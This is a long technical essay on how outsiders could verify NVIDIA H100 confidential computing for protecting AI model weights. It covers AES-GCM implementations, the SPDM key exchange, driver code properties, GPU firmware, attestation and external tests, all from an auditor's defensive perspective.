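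Operators often run AI software in containers, which package an application with the libraries it needs. Ubuntu's developers made NVIDIA's connecting library available inside containers but left each container's operator to supply a matching OpenSSL (Launchpad, *Provide all available pkcs11 userspace binaries for container consumption*). An administrator who replaces OpenSSL in the CVM can easily overlook the copy in the model server's container, and the server may then still encrypt the weights with that old copy.

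Debian's *libnvidia-pkcs11-openssl3* package, which contains NVIDIA's library, accepts OpenSSL 3.0.0 or later, so an operator can change OpenSSL without changing the driver. But NVIDIA releases driver and CUDA versions in pairs, such as driver 580.65.06 with CUDA 13.0. An update could change how CUDA calls OpenSSL, and NVIDIA could start linking OpenSSL statically. The operator would have to retest the replacement after every update and could not count on NVIDIA's help if it failed.

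A FIPS 140 certificate applies to a particular version of a cryptographic module, so a customer that requires one cannot accept a new library because of its proofs alone. Ho and colleagues say the FIPS process expects a shared library with a stable interface, whereas Rust programs usually include all their libraries in one file. They say Microsoft's plan to ship the compiled Rust code as part of SymCrypt preserves the certification.

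No one seems to have published a report of running NVIDIA's encrypted channel with verified AES-GCM code. PipeLLM shows that CUDA and the GPU accept ciphertext from other software, so the main obstacles are the adapter, speed and support. For someone who wants to try this now, EverCrypt has the most complete proof, while AWS-LC has the advantage that Amazon maintains it and reruns its proofs.

### What remains unproved

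The closed CUDA library would still choose the key, the IV and the buffers for each message.

A proof of AES-GCM may not rule out attacks through shared buffers. Proofs of cryptographic code normally assume that nothing else reads or changes a function's buffers while it runs, but OpenSSL writes CUDA's ciphertext directly into shared memory, which the host can read and change. If a function copies the plaintext to the output buffer and then encrypts it there, its final result is correct, but the host has had time to read the plaintext. If a function instead writes the ciphertext to the buffer and reads it back to compute the tag, the host can change the ciphertext in between. The function then produces a valid tag for the changed version, and the GPU accepts altered weights. There are no reports of such attacks on NVIDIA's channel, and whether they would work depends on how the installed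 code uses its buffers.

An outsider can prevent both attacks by having the adapter encrypt each message in private memory and copy only the finished ciphertext to the shared buffer, as PipeLLM already does. The extra copy takes some time, although Tan and colleagues note that copying within memory is faster than sending data over PCIe. When data comes back from the GPU, the adapter should copy the ciphertext into private memory before checking the tag, so that the host cannot change the ciphertext after the check.

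The adapter could also store every IV used under each key and return an error instead of encrypting when one repeats. At 517 kilobytes per message, the IVs for a 140-gigabyte load would take up only about 3 megabytes. Tan and colleagues found that NVIDIA stores the count in a cyclic code instead of ordinary binary, so checking only that each IV is larger than the last would not work. Unlike a proof, this check would only catch a repeated IV at run time, and an adapter in one process would not detect IVs that another process had used with the same key.

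A wrong key is less dangerous when the GPU expects a different one, because the tag check fails and the copy stops. However, nothing in the adapter can show that CUDA sends all the weights through OpenSSL. An operator can compare the number of bytes encrypted with the number loaded, as Asad and Grunseid did for data returning from the GPU. If the totals match, all the weights probably went through the cipher, but CUDA could also have written a plaintext copy to shared memory. Ruling that out would require a proof about the CUDA library, which only someone with its source code could write.

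## Verify the key exchange and the driver code around it

A verified AES-GCM routine does not protect data if the host knows the key. The CUDA driver gets its keys from the kernel-mode driver, which derives them from a secret it establishes with the GPU at start-up. NVIDIA publishes the kernel-mode driver's source, so outsiders can examine the CPU's half of this exchange and the code that uses the keys.

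### How the driver and the GPU agree on a secret

When the CVM starts, it shares no key with the GPU, and the host relays every message between them. They use SPDM, a standard from the industry group DMTF. The driver is the requester, which asks the questions, and the GSP is the responder. SPDM has several handshake modes. The one based on certificates suits a GPU that has its own certificate, and it works like this:

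1. The driver asks which SPDM versions and features the GSP supports, and the two agree on algorithms.
2. The GSP sends its certificates.
3. The driver picks a secret random number *a* and sends a public value A computed from it.
4. The GSP picks its own secret number *b* and sends the matching public value B, with a signature over the conversation so far, including A and B.
5. The driver checks the signature, and both ends compute the same shared secret.
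6. Each end proves that it has the secret by sending a keyed hash of the conversation.

Steps 3 to 5 are a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Suppose both ends know the prime 23 and the base 5. The driver picks *a* = 7 and sends 5^7 mod 23, which is 17. The GSP picks *b* = 3 and sends 5^3 mod 23, which is 10. The driver then computes 10^7 mod 23 and the GSP computes 17^3 mod 23, and both get 14. The host has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10. With numbers this small it could find *a* by trial, but real exchanges use values hundreds of bits long, usually on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to find *a* from those.

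Without the signature, the host could run one key exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, and read everything sent between them. The signature prevents this because the host can't sign its own public value with the GPU's key. The signature also covers the first step, so the host can't make the driver and the GPU use a weaker algorithm without being detected.

Both ends put the shared secret through a one-way function to get a master secret, and derive the 44 session keys from that. A derivation of this kind has the form

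session key = F(master secret, label)

where the label identifies the key's purpose. F is one-way, so a thief with one session key cannot work back to the master secret or across to another key. This requires every key to have a different label. *机密计算* lists the files that an auditor would read to check this, which include `conf_compute_keystore.c` and a second file for the H100's generation.

The numbers *a* and *b* should be new in each session. Then an attacker who extracts the GPU's signing key years later could impersonate the GPU but not decrypt traffic recorded earlier. A stolen master secret is worse, because it lets the attacker decrypt all recorded traffic from its session.

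Once the session exists, the CUDA driver calls GetKMB to fetch its copies of the user-mode keys. The kernel-mode driver has to refuse a process that asks for a kernel-mode key or for the keys to a channel it doesn't own. Someone could prove that the published code does this. The proof would not show that two processes are isolated from each other if their channels use the same logical copy engine, because NVIDIA gives those channels the same key.

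### Which checks tie the session to the attested GPU

A secure session with the wrong device does not protect the CVM's data. The host could connect the CVM to a device the host controls and forward the attestation requests to a genuine H100 elsewhere. The verifier would see a valid report, but the host would hold the session keys.

Gu and colleagues describe the verifier's checks. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies two, one for its permanent identity key and one for the attestation key that signs reports. The kernel-mode driver supplies the other three, which complete the chain up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces this root with its own local copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

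The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a different version of the measured firmware gives a different key. The verifier checks the report's signature with the attestation certificate. It then downloads the reference values for the driver and firmware versions listed in the report and checks NVIDIA's signature on them.

These checks prove that a genuine GPU exists and signed a report. To tie that GPU to the session, an auditor should confirm three more things in the driver's source:

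- The driver rejects a handshake whose signature it can't verify.
- The key that signs the handshake belongs to the certificate chain that the verifier checks.
- The request for the report goes to the device at the other end of the session, and includes a fresh random number so that the host can't answer with an old report.

Forwarding fails if the same attestation key signs both the handshake and the report, because the host can't produce the handshake signature for its own device. Gu and colleagues do not say which key signs the handshake.

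After a successful check, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state. *机密计算* reproduces the fields of the driver's `RmConfidentialCompute` configuration setting. Judging by their names, one enables a developer mode and another turns the check for ready GPUs on or off. Whoever configures the CVM can therefore presumably let programs use a GPU that nobody has attested, so the CVM's own attestation has to cover this setting as well as the driver.

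### What the protocol proofs cover

SPDM borrows much of its design from TLS 1.3, whose designers invited cryptographers to analyse drafts. Those analyses found several flaws before publication. By contrast, the only security analysis of SPDM that DMTF had published was a three-page threat model in a white paper, with mitigations as general as using stronger authentication.

Academic cryptographers later analysed SPDM 1.2 with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols. The user describes the messages and each party's rules, and Tamarin assumes an attacker who can read, drop, replay and alter everything on the network. It then searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated property, such as the secrecy of the session key. If the search ends without finding an attack, this proves the property for any number of sessions.

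The first models treated SPDM's three handshake modes separately and established their main security properties. A later model allowed an attacker to mix the modes, and Tamarin found that an attacker could begin a session in one mode, finish it in another, and be accepted by the responder as someone who knew a pre-shared key. The researchers carried out this attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, and DMTF rated it critical. DMTF then changed both the library and the standard, and the researchers proved that the corrected protocol resists attacks of this kind.

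The flaw concerned the pre-shared key mode, and a GPU that identifies itself with a certificate has no obvious need for that mode. An auditor can see in NVIDIA's source which mode the driver requests. Whether the GSP would accept a different mode depends on its firmware, which is closed.

Tamarin assumes that cryptography is perfect, so nobody can open a ciphertext without its key and every random number is unpredictable. Its proofs therefore don't cover a program that parses a certificate badly, picks *a* from a weak random source or forgets to check the signature. They apply to NVIDIA's session only if both ends follow the modelled protocol, and outsiders can check this for only one end.

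### Proofs about SPDM code

The driver includes a copy of libspdm, a C library that parses certificates and messages from the device before the driver has authenticated it. The host may have replaced that device, so a buffer overflow in the parser would give the host a way into the CVM. The parser's memory safety is therefore the first property to prove about this code.

The second is that the code follows the protocol's state machine, accepting each message only at the right stage. The attack that mixed modes succeeded because libspdm accepted a closing message that did not belong to the handshake in progress.

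The cryptography is easier to replace. The directory listing in *机密计算* shows that libspdm has a separate interface for cryptographic functions. An outsider could connect verified code for the hash function, key derivation and elliptic-curve arithmetic to that interface and rebuild the driver, but the message handling would remain unproved.

AdaCore, a company that makes programming tools, has published an SPDM responder that it generated from a formal description of the messages. The code is in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove that a program has no run-time errors such as buffer overflows. Such a proof does not show that the handshake is secure. The GPU is the responder in this exchange, so only NVIDIA could install AdaCore's code on an H100. An outsider who wants a verified requester for the driver would probably have to build one.

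Anyone verifying the GPU's side would first have to find out which program contains the responder. Gu and colleagues write in one place that the driver sets up the SPDM session before the GSP's resource-management firmware starts, and in another that key negotiation begins once that firmware is running.

### What to prove about the code that uses the keys

The published UVM driver is a good place to start because its functions for encrypting and decrypting pages are short enough to read in an afternoon. Five properties matter most in this driver and the kernel-mode driver.

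**The driver never skips encryption by mistake.** The UVM driver checks a stored value for the GPU's mode to decide whether to encrypt. If the value were wrongly "none", the driver would not create its pool of encrypted staging buffers. A GPU attached to a CVM can read only shared memory, so an unencrypted copy would put plaintext weights where the host can read them. A proof should show that the host can't change this value after attestation.

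**Plaintext stays in private memory.** When the UVM driver copies data back from the GPU, `encrypted_memcopy_gpu_to_cpu` decrypts it into a buffer that the caller chooses. According to the comment reproduced in *机密计算*, this buffer may be in protected or unprotected memory. The function could therefore write plaintext to shared memory and still meet its specification. One call path to the function starts from a command that lets tools such as debuggers read a process's memory. A proof has to cover every such path and show that the destination is private.

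The driver copies ciphertext out of shared memory before checking it, and an adapter for CUDA copies must do the same. Otherwise, the host can leave the genuine bytes in place while the decryption function computes the tag, then change them before the function decrypts them, a flaw known as a double fetch.

The kernel-mode driver avoids the problem for control messages. Gu and colleagues found that it copies each reply from the GSP into private memory before it checks and decrypts it. The UVM driver instead passes the addresses of the buffer and tag in shared memory to the decryption function. Whether the host could exploit this depends on the underlying code in `ccsl.c` and the cryptographic library. If that code reads each block once and uses the same copy for the check and the decryption, the attack fails.

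Like CUDA, the UVM driver encrypts outgoing weights directly into the shared buffer, so the library it calls must not read the ciphertext back from that buffer to compute the tag.

**The driver bounds every number that the host can change.** Each control message queue has 63 slots, and each message's header gives the number of slots the message occupies. The host can alter this count and the queue's read and write positions. Before using them, the driver has to check that each position is between 0 and 62 and that the count is at most 63. Otherwise it could read past the queue or overflow the private buffer that receives the copy. The header also has room for associated data, and an auditor should find out which header fields the driver includes there, because a key protects only those.

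Fault reports need the same care. Each encrypted report has a plaintext "valid" byte beside it, which the tag covers. According to NVIDIA's header file, the driver passes this byte to the decryption function by value, so the host can't change the copy the function uses. The driver must also use that copy afterwards instead of rereading the byte. When the driver skips reports, a separate function moves the IV count forward. If the host could influence how far the count advances, later reports would fail their tag checks, which would cause an outage but not a leak.

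**The driver erases keys when it has finished with them.** The interface is supposed to clear a channel's encryption context when the channel closes. C compilers sometimes remove code that overwrites memory nobody reads again, so verification has to cover the compiled driver as well as the source. The key itself must stay in the driver's key store as long as another channel uses it.

Comments in the source code can help with writing the specification, but they aren't always right. According to a comment in NVIDIA's header, SEC2 writes the tag when the GPU encrypts a page. According to another comment in the same driver, SEC2 doesn't support encryption. The code uses a copy engine to encrypt instead.

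### Which tools suit this code

The loop that encrypts pages for the GPU shows what a small proof would involve. The driver divides the staging buffer into slots of one page each, normally 512 slots in a buffer of 2 mebibytes. The slot for page i starts at

base + 4,096 × i

The driver calculates this address once, for the first page, and adds 4,096 after every page. It does the same for the address it gives the copy engine. The proof must show that, on each pass through the loop, the CPU's pointer and the GPU's address both refer to slot i, and i is less than 512. This implies that the driver never writes outside the buffer and that the GPU decrypts the page the CPU has just encrypted.

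In other functions, the driver checks the size of a copy only with an assertion. If NVIDIA's release builds leave assertions out, nothing in those functions stops an oversized copy from running past the staging buffer, so the proof must show that every caller passes a safe size.

| Tool | How it works | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | Unrolls loops a fixed number of times and asks a solver whether any input causes an error | Bounds and double fetches in short functions, such as the page loop with its 512 steps |
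| Frama-C | Checks C functions against conditions that the programmer writes beside them | Requirements that pass from function to function, such as "this buffer is private" |
| SAW | Compares a function's result with a mathematical specification | The encryption and key-derivation code |
| Static analysers and fuzzers | Search for suspicious patterns or feed the code unusual inputs | The whole driver, to find errors without proving their absence |

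All of these tools normally assume that memory changes only when the program writes to it. That is false for a buffer that the host can write, so the tools need to be adjusted. For example, the person doing the proof can set up CBMC so that every read from shared memory may return any value. A function that reads the ciphertext twice would then fail the proof unless it was safe whatever the second read returned.

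Verifying the whole driver isn't realistic. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of C, and its developers needed roughly twenty person-years for the design, code and proofs. NVIDIA's published driver is far larger, it interacts with undocumented hardware, and NVIDIA changes it with each release.

A better plan is to move every access to shared memory into one small module and prove the five properties about that module. The rest of the driver would get only private copies of checked data. If the module were written in Rust, it could be verified with the method that Ho and colleagues used for SymCrypt. At the few dollars per line they reported, verifying a thousand lines would cost several thousand dollars. Driver code would probably cost more, because the cryptographic code they verified didn't involve locks or devices. NVIDIA could do this in its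 own source. An outside group could do it too, but would have to reapply its changes to every new release.

### How reliable the surrounding code is

The module would still run in the same kernel as the rest of the driver. Kernel code can normally read and write all kernel memory, including the master secret, so an error in an unrelated part of the driver could expose every session key.

NVIDIA's recent security bulletins suggest that such errors are common. The bulletin of 30 September 2026 disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in the display driver and NVIDIA's software for virtual GPUs, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Of these, 98 were in the display driver, and NVIDIA rated 63 of those high severity and 35 medium. They affect Windows and Linux drivers, including the kernel-mode code and firmware. The causes include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use of freed memory,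 integer overflows and faulty access checks. Possible results include code execution and information leaks.

The May bulletin was much shorter, with 14 vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst was a use-after-free error with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) covers the 12 that affect Linux.

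The number of reported flaws depends on how hard people search, so the rise from 14 to 98 in four months doesn't show that the driver became seven times worse. NVIDIA may have published the results of a large review. The totals also don't separate out the flaws that a hostile host could exploit. Many driver bugs require a program that already runs on the same machine, which for a CVM means a program inside it. The flaws a host could exploit are in code that reads shared memory or GPU registers, and an operator would have to go through the bulletin entry by entry to find them.

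The types of error still help show which proofs would be useful. Proofs of memory safety prevent out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-free errors in the code they cover. A proof that AES-GCM is correct would not have prevented any of the bugs elsewhere in the driver.

Operators also have to install the fixes. NVIDIA told GamingOnLinux that the 570 series had reached end of life, so the May fixes don't include it. One of the two releases that Gu and colleagues tested, 570.86.15, belongs to that series. If a verified component is built for an old release, operators may be tempted to stay on that release, and the unfixed bugs around the component could then do more harm than the proof prevents.

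### The keys depend on the CVM's isolation

Every session key on the CPU's side is in the CVM's private memory, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection can take the keys even if the handshake was secure. Half of the dozen papers and security reviews that Gu and colleagues cite on flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX date from 2025 or 2026.

Some of these attacks require only control of the host's software. The host can interrupt the CVM after almost every instruction, or read the processor's performance counters, to infer what the program is doing. Code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets reveals much less to such an attacker, which is a good reason to prefer an AES-GCM implementation with a proof of that property. AMD and Intel have to fix the underlying flaws in microcode and firmware, and the host's owner has to install the updates. The model's owner can check the installed versions through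 the CPU's attestation report.

Other attacks need physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers placed inexpensive devices between the CPU and its memory modules and recorded or redirected the encrypted traffic. These server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can see when a value returns to an earlier state and can sometimes recover a cryptographic key from the pattern. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the leak comes from the stored values, not the timing. AMD and Intel do not promise to stop such attacks, although an untrusted data-centre operator is well placed to carry them out.

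An attacker who obtained the CPU's attestation key this way could impersonate a genuine CVM. The model's owner would then send the disk key to the attacker, who could decrypt the weights without access to the PCIe channel.

Attacks that restore old contents of the CVM's memory threaten the channel more directly, because they could return the driver's IV counter to an earlier value. The host would then have two messages encrypted with the same keystream, even if the proofs of the cipher, the handshake and the counter were all correct.

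## Judge the GPU's closed firmware and AES hardware

On the GPU, a copy engine decrypts the weights and checks their authentication tags in hardware, using keys that closed firmware manages. Only NVIDIA, or someone it gives access to, could prove that the GPU's side of the channel is correct. Outsiders can check which firmware a GPU runs and test how the GPU behaves, and NVIDIA has published a little about its own proofs.

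### How the GPU checks its firmware at start-up

In a secure boot, each program checks the signature on the next one before starting it. An NVIDIA engineer gave the order for the H100 in a forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* It runs from a separate controller on the circuit board, if there is one, to the FSP, then the GSP, then SEC2. Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written for developers of an open-source NVIDIA driver, fill in the steps:

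1. The board's controller, a Microchip part that manages the flash memory, checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM, which is code fixed in the chip at manufacture, checks it again.
2. The kernel-mode driver waits until the FSP is ready. It puts the GSP's firmware in shared memory and sends the FSP the address of a small first program, along with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
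3. The FSP copies the small program into the GPU, checks its signature and starts it.
4. The small program copies in the much larger resource-management firmware, checks that and starts it on the GSP.
5. The GSP starts SEC2.

Steps 3 and 4 copy the firmware before checking it. This order matters because the host can write to shared memory. If the GPU checked the firmware in place and copied it afterwards, the host could replace it between the two steps.

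The public key in step 2 arrives in the same message as the signature. Anyone can make a key pair and sign their own firmware, so the check protects against forged firmware only if the FSP also confirms that the key belongs to NVIDIA. The chip presumably stores a fingerprint of NVIDIA's key for this purpose, but the kernel documentation doesn't mention one.

No outsider has seen step 5, because it happens entirely inside the GPU. The order may differ on newer chips. The Linux kernel documentation describes one procedure for Hopper and Blackwell that starts the GSP without SEC2. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that suggests SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell.

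Secure boot keeps out firmware that NVIDIA did not sign. It does nothing about mistakes in firmware that NVIDIA did sign.

### What the attestation report leaves out

The attestation report shows the customer the result of the boot. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU's measurements for the report include the fuses that control debugging and firmware revocation, the signatures of the loaded firmware, the state of the PCIe firewall and the choice between production and development mode. A customer can therefore detect open debug interfaces, which would be a serious risk to the weights.

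The measurements cover only selected parts of the GPU's state, because measuring every register and all of its memory would be impractical. A register that NVIDIA did not select could hold a dangerous value without changing the report.

The verifier uses the reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw will pass unless NVIDIA has revoked its values. Customers should therefore set their own minimum version and not rely on a pass from the verifier.

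They should also reject DevTools, a development mode that lets programmers measure performance. NVIDIA's descriptions of it conflict. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say that the protections are off, though the driver follows the same paths as in production. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that encryption stays on and the only change is that performance counters become available. The attestation report records the mode, so a verifier can refuse it whichever description is correct.

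Attestation provides the least evidence about the AES hardware, because the GPU can hash its firmware but not its own circuits. A certificate identifies the chip as a genuine H100, and the customer learns nothing more about the copy engine. A design flaw would be present in every H100, and all of them would still pass attestation.

NVIDIA's talk and patents disagree about which processor signs the report. In the forum thread, the engineer also explained that the GSP runs several isolated programs, called partitions, and that one handles SPDM messages while another signs them for attestation. This is the most specific account so far, and it gives anyone who gets access to the source a place to start.

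### Testing the GPU from outside

An outsider can learn a good deal about the GPU by sending it data and checking what comes back. The verified sender described earlier is well suited to this because, if the CPU's AES-GCM code has been proved correct, any disagreement with the GPU points to a fault in the GPU or in the unverified code in between.

A first test would send data of many lengths, including some that aren't multiples of 16 bytes, because partial blocks are a common source of errors. A small GPU program would then compute a checksum of the data inside the protected region, and the tester would compare it with the expected value. Reading the data back over PCIe instead would make a fault harder to locate, because it would test decryption and encryption together.

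A tester can use the same adapter to send deliberately wrong data, which the GPU cannot distinguish from data changed by a hostile host. A tester who owns the whole server can also change the bounce buffer from the host, as a real attacker would.

| Test | Correct behaviour | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Send valid messages of many lengths | Checksums match | The two ends implement AES-GCM differently |
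| Flip one ciphertext bit in the first, a middle and the last block | Every transfer fails | The tag check does not cover the whole message |
| Flip each of the 128 tag bits in turn | All 128 transfers fail | The engine ignores part of the tag |
| Send an earlier message again with its original tag | The transfer fails | The GPU does not keep its own count |
| Read the destination after a failed transfer | No unverified plaintext | The engine writes data before it has checked the tag |

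If an engine compared only 32 of the tag's 128 bits, an attacker could forge a message after about four billion random guesses, and normal use would never expose the fault. The tag test would find it within 128 attempts by flipping the bits one at a time, though each failed check may crash the program and force a restart.

Reading the destination after a failure is harder, because the error may also shut down the program that owns the memory. The tester might have to modify the published kernel-mode driver, which can read protected memory through the GSP. The result would show whether the copy engine holds data back until the tag matches, which is not clear from the UVM driver's source.

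Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU rejects altered and replayed messages. An operator who has run these tests no longer has to rely on NVIDIA for this claim, at least for the installed release.

**How much a successful test proves.** Suppose a fault in the decryption circuit affects one block in N, at random. A test of n blocks misses it with probability of about

e^(−n/N)

Loading 140 gigabytes of weights sends 8.75 billion blocks. If all of them arrive correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that any such fault affects fewer than one block in 2.9 billion. To rule out a fault that affects one block in 2^60 with the same confidence, the tester would have to send data at 5.83 gigabytes per second for about 300 years.

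Tests cover keys much less thoroughly than data. One session has only eight host-to-device user keys, and the driver can load only once each time the GPU boots, so new keys normally require a reset. A thousand resets would test at most 8,000 keys, which would rule out only faults that affect more than about one key in 2,700.

The main risk to secrecy is that the GPU could accept forged data, or leak keys or weights, while passing every ordinary transfer test. Random faults are less serious because if the GPU computes a tag wrongly, genuine data fails the check and somebody notices. But a circuit could, for example, behave normally until it received one particular 128-bit value and then switch off the tag check. Random testing would almost certainly never send that value.

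**Looking for leaked keys.** For a given key, IV and plaintext, AES-GCM has only one correct ciphertext and tag. When the GPU sends data to the CPU, the UVM driver decrypts it with an IV that the driver recorded itself, so the GPU can't hide key bits in the ciphertext without failing the tag check. Faulty or malicious firmware would have to leak them another way, such as through the plaintext completion counters, the readable registers or the timing of its replies. It could also hide them in the copy of the IV that the GPU writes to system memory, because the UVM driver doesn't use that copy to decrypt. A tester could check for this by comparing the copy with the recorded IV.

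The tester can also get the user-mode session keys from the CPU's side and search for them in shared memory and in the registers the host can read. This would find a key that the firmware had left there in plaintext, but not one it had scrambled first.

The key exchange is difficult to test too. The GSP has to pick an unpredictable secret number for each session. If it picked from only 2^32 possibilities, the host could try them all. A tester could detect this by collecting the GSP's public values and looking for a repeat, but would expect to need about 77,000 sessions, or nearly two months at one minute per reset. A generator that never repeated would pass this test even if NVIDIA or an intruder could predict its output.

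### What a certificate would cover

Laboratories that test for FIPS 140 certificates can check more than a customer can, because the manufacturer has to show them the design. A slide by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud lists "FIPS 140-3 Level 2 Cryptography" among Hopper's security features but gives no certificate number, so the phrase could refer to a completed validation or to a design goal. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not cover certifications in their white paper. A customer who needs a certificate can look the GPU up in NIST's public lists of validated algorithms and modules, and ask NVIDIA which entry applies.

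An algorithm certificate means that an implementation passed NIST's known-answer tests. For AES-GCM decryption, these include messages with wrong tags, which the implementation must reject. A module certificate covers a defined set of hardware and firmware, along with its key handling, self-tests and documentation. Level 2 adds requirements, such as that physical tampering leave visible evidence. The laboratory checks the design against the standard's requirements but does not search for every way to attack the firmware.

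The customer should check three details of any entry. It has to name the right hardware, because the H100 has AES circuits in both the GSP and the copy engines, and a certificate for the GSP's circuit would not cover a weight transfer. It has to list decryption with AES-256 in GCM mode. Its firmware version should also match the installed one, which it often doesn't, because validation takes many months and NVIDIA releases new firmware with its drivers.

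### Which firmware NVIDIA has proved

NVIDIA uses formal verification on some of its firmware. According to *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra* (Ochem, 2020), the company has been investigating SPARK for its most sensitive firmware since 2018. SPARK is a restricted version of the Ada language. The programmer writes conditions next to each function, and the tools prove that the code meets them. For example, a function that copies n bytes into a 4,096-byte buffer would require n to be at most 4,096, and the tools would have to prove this for every call.

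Most of the public information comes from AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools and has an interest in presenting them favorably. Its case study, *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era*, says that NVIDIA uses SPARK to show that its most critical components have no run-time errors and to prove that its root-of-trust applications conform to their specifications. This makes it more likely that Nertney and Mandakolathur's remark about formal verification and roots of trust refers to real work at NVIDIA, but the case study doesn't say which chips or specifications are involved.

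AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes the project that matters most for protecting the weights, an SPDM responder that AdaCore developed with NVIDIA. The responder is the code for the GPU's side of the key exchange. It has to read messages from the host's side before any shared key exists, so an error in it would be unusually useful to an attacker.

SPDM messages are hard to read safely because some fields are present only if others have certain values. AdaCore's tool RecordFlux lets engineers describe such formats precisely and generates the SPARK code that reads them. In the RecordFlux paper's small example, a message starts with a tag. Tag 1 is followed by a length and that many bytes of data, while tag 3 ends the message. The proofs guarantee that the generated code never tries to read a length from a message with tag 3 and never reads beyond the end of the buffer. OpenSSL's Heartbleed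 bug of 2014 let attackers read secrets from servers' memory because OpenSSL used a length field of this kind without checking it.

For SPDM, the engineers wrote about 3,000 lines of specification, from which RecordFlux generated 135,000 lines of SPARK. The compiled protocol code took up less than 35 kilobytes on a 64-bit RISC-V processor. The tools proved that the generated code has no buffer overflows, integer overflows or other run-time errors, and that it reads conditional fields only when they exist. The team also ran its test tool against the responder in the library that NVIDIA's driver uses, then called OpenSPDM, to check that a complete key exchange was possible.

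The paper reports no proofs of the cryptographic functions, the GPU's random number generator or the secrecy of the session keys. The project covered only part of SPDM 1.1, while the researchers who found the mode-mixing attack analysed version 1.2. AdaCore's list of the project's messages doesn't include those for the pre-shared key mode, which the attack needed.

It isn't publicly known whether this responder runs on the H100. The paper says that the library "will be integrated" into firmware for NVIDIA's processors, but doesn't name a GPU. The H100 is plausible because its GSP is a RISC-V processor with a separate SPDM partition, and the paper came out five months before early access to confidential computing opened. AdaCore published a version of the code, so anyone can rerun its proofs, but nobody outside NVIDIA can tell whether the firmware in a given GPU was built from that source.

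The GSP's partitions rely on a separation kernel, a small operating system whose only job is to keep programs apart. RISC-V International describes it as isolating the parts of the GSP that serve different virtual machines. If it works, a bug in the huge resource manager doesn't expose the attestation partition's signing key. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?*, an AI-written summary of a 2025 talk by two NVIDIA engineers, says that this kernel is formally verified and written in SPARK. The summary is weak evidence, but SPARK would suit a kernel like this because it is small and everything else depends on it.

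The same engineers, Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic, spoke at the DEF CON security conference that year. In the extracts quoted in AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Mitic explains that NVIDIA does not write everything in SPARK. When SPARK code calls a function in C or assembly, the tools prove that the inputs are valid, but NVIDIA has to test whether the function works correctly. Proofs must have the same limit when firmware uses a hardware engine. They can show that the firmware loads the right key into the copy engine, but they have to assume that the engine then computes AES-GCM correctly.

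NVIDIA's other published SPARK work is for cars. Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* reports that NVIDIA chose SPARK for critical parts of its driving software and, with AdaCore, published its development process as an open document. The document does not cover the H100, but it shows that NVIDIA can explain how it verifies software without releasing the software.

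### How to prove an AES circuit correct

An AES circuit has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to test, but a proof can check the circuit one part at a time. AES-256 encrypts a block in 14 rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, mixes the bytes and XORs the result with part of the expanded key.

The S-box takes one byte, so a tool can check all 256 inputs. The mixing step consists only of XORs, which solvers handle well. Once the tool has proved one round correct for every input and round key, only the key expansion and the control logic remain to be verified. The control logic has to run 14 rounds in the right order and skip the mixing step in the last.

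The multiplier for the authentication tag takes two 128-bit inputs, so it has too many input pairs to test one by one. In this field, multiplying the XOR of two blocks by H gives the XOR of their separate products, and the same holds for the other input. If a tool first proves that the circuit has this property, the 128 × 128 = 16,384 products in which each input has a single 1 bit determine all the rest.

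A copy engine needs further proofs about its control logic:

- It releases no plaintext until the tag has matched.
- It moves the IV on exactly once for each message.
- No command can read a key back out.
- Data from the protected region never leaves unencrypted.

Model checkers suit these properties because they explore every state a circuit can reach. Chip companies use them routinely, and NVIDIA may well have checked its copy engines this way, but it doesn't report doing so in its white papers or conference slides.

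OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design that Google and the non-profit company lowRISC announced in 2019, is an example of what can be checked when a circuit is public. The source code for its AES unit is available in a hardware description language. The developers check the unit's arithmetic mainly by simulation, comparing its outputs with those of an established software library. They use formal verification to check whether the chip's power consumption could reveal its key.

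The unit's defence is masking, which splits each secret value v into two parts, a random number r and v XOR r. Either part alone looks random, so someone who measures one wire learns nothing. A mistake in the circuit could briefly bring the parts together on one wire. Alma, a tool from Graz University of Technology, searches the circuit for such wires, and OpenTitan's developers have applied it to the S-box, the hardest part to mask.

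So even this open design does not come with a complete proof that it computes AES correctly. Unlike with the H100, anyone who wants such a proof can write one. They would still have to trust the tools that turn the source into gates and the factory that makes the chip.

### Whether NVIDIA should publish the firmware

NVIDIA has reasons to keep its firmware closed. The GSP's resource manager runs the whole GPU, so its source would reveal a lot about the hardware to competitors. Attackers would find mistakes faster with the source, and operators often take months to install fixes. NVIDIA could not fix a mistake in the boot ROM. Its protected memory grew out of a feature that keeps films from being copied as they play, and agreements with film studios may also restrict what NVIDIA can say about code that the two features share.

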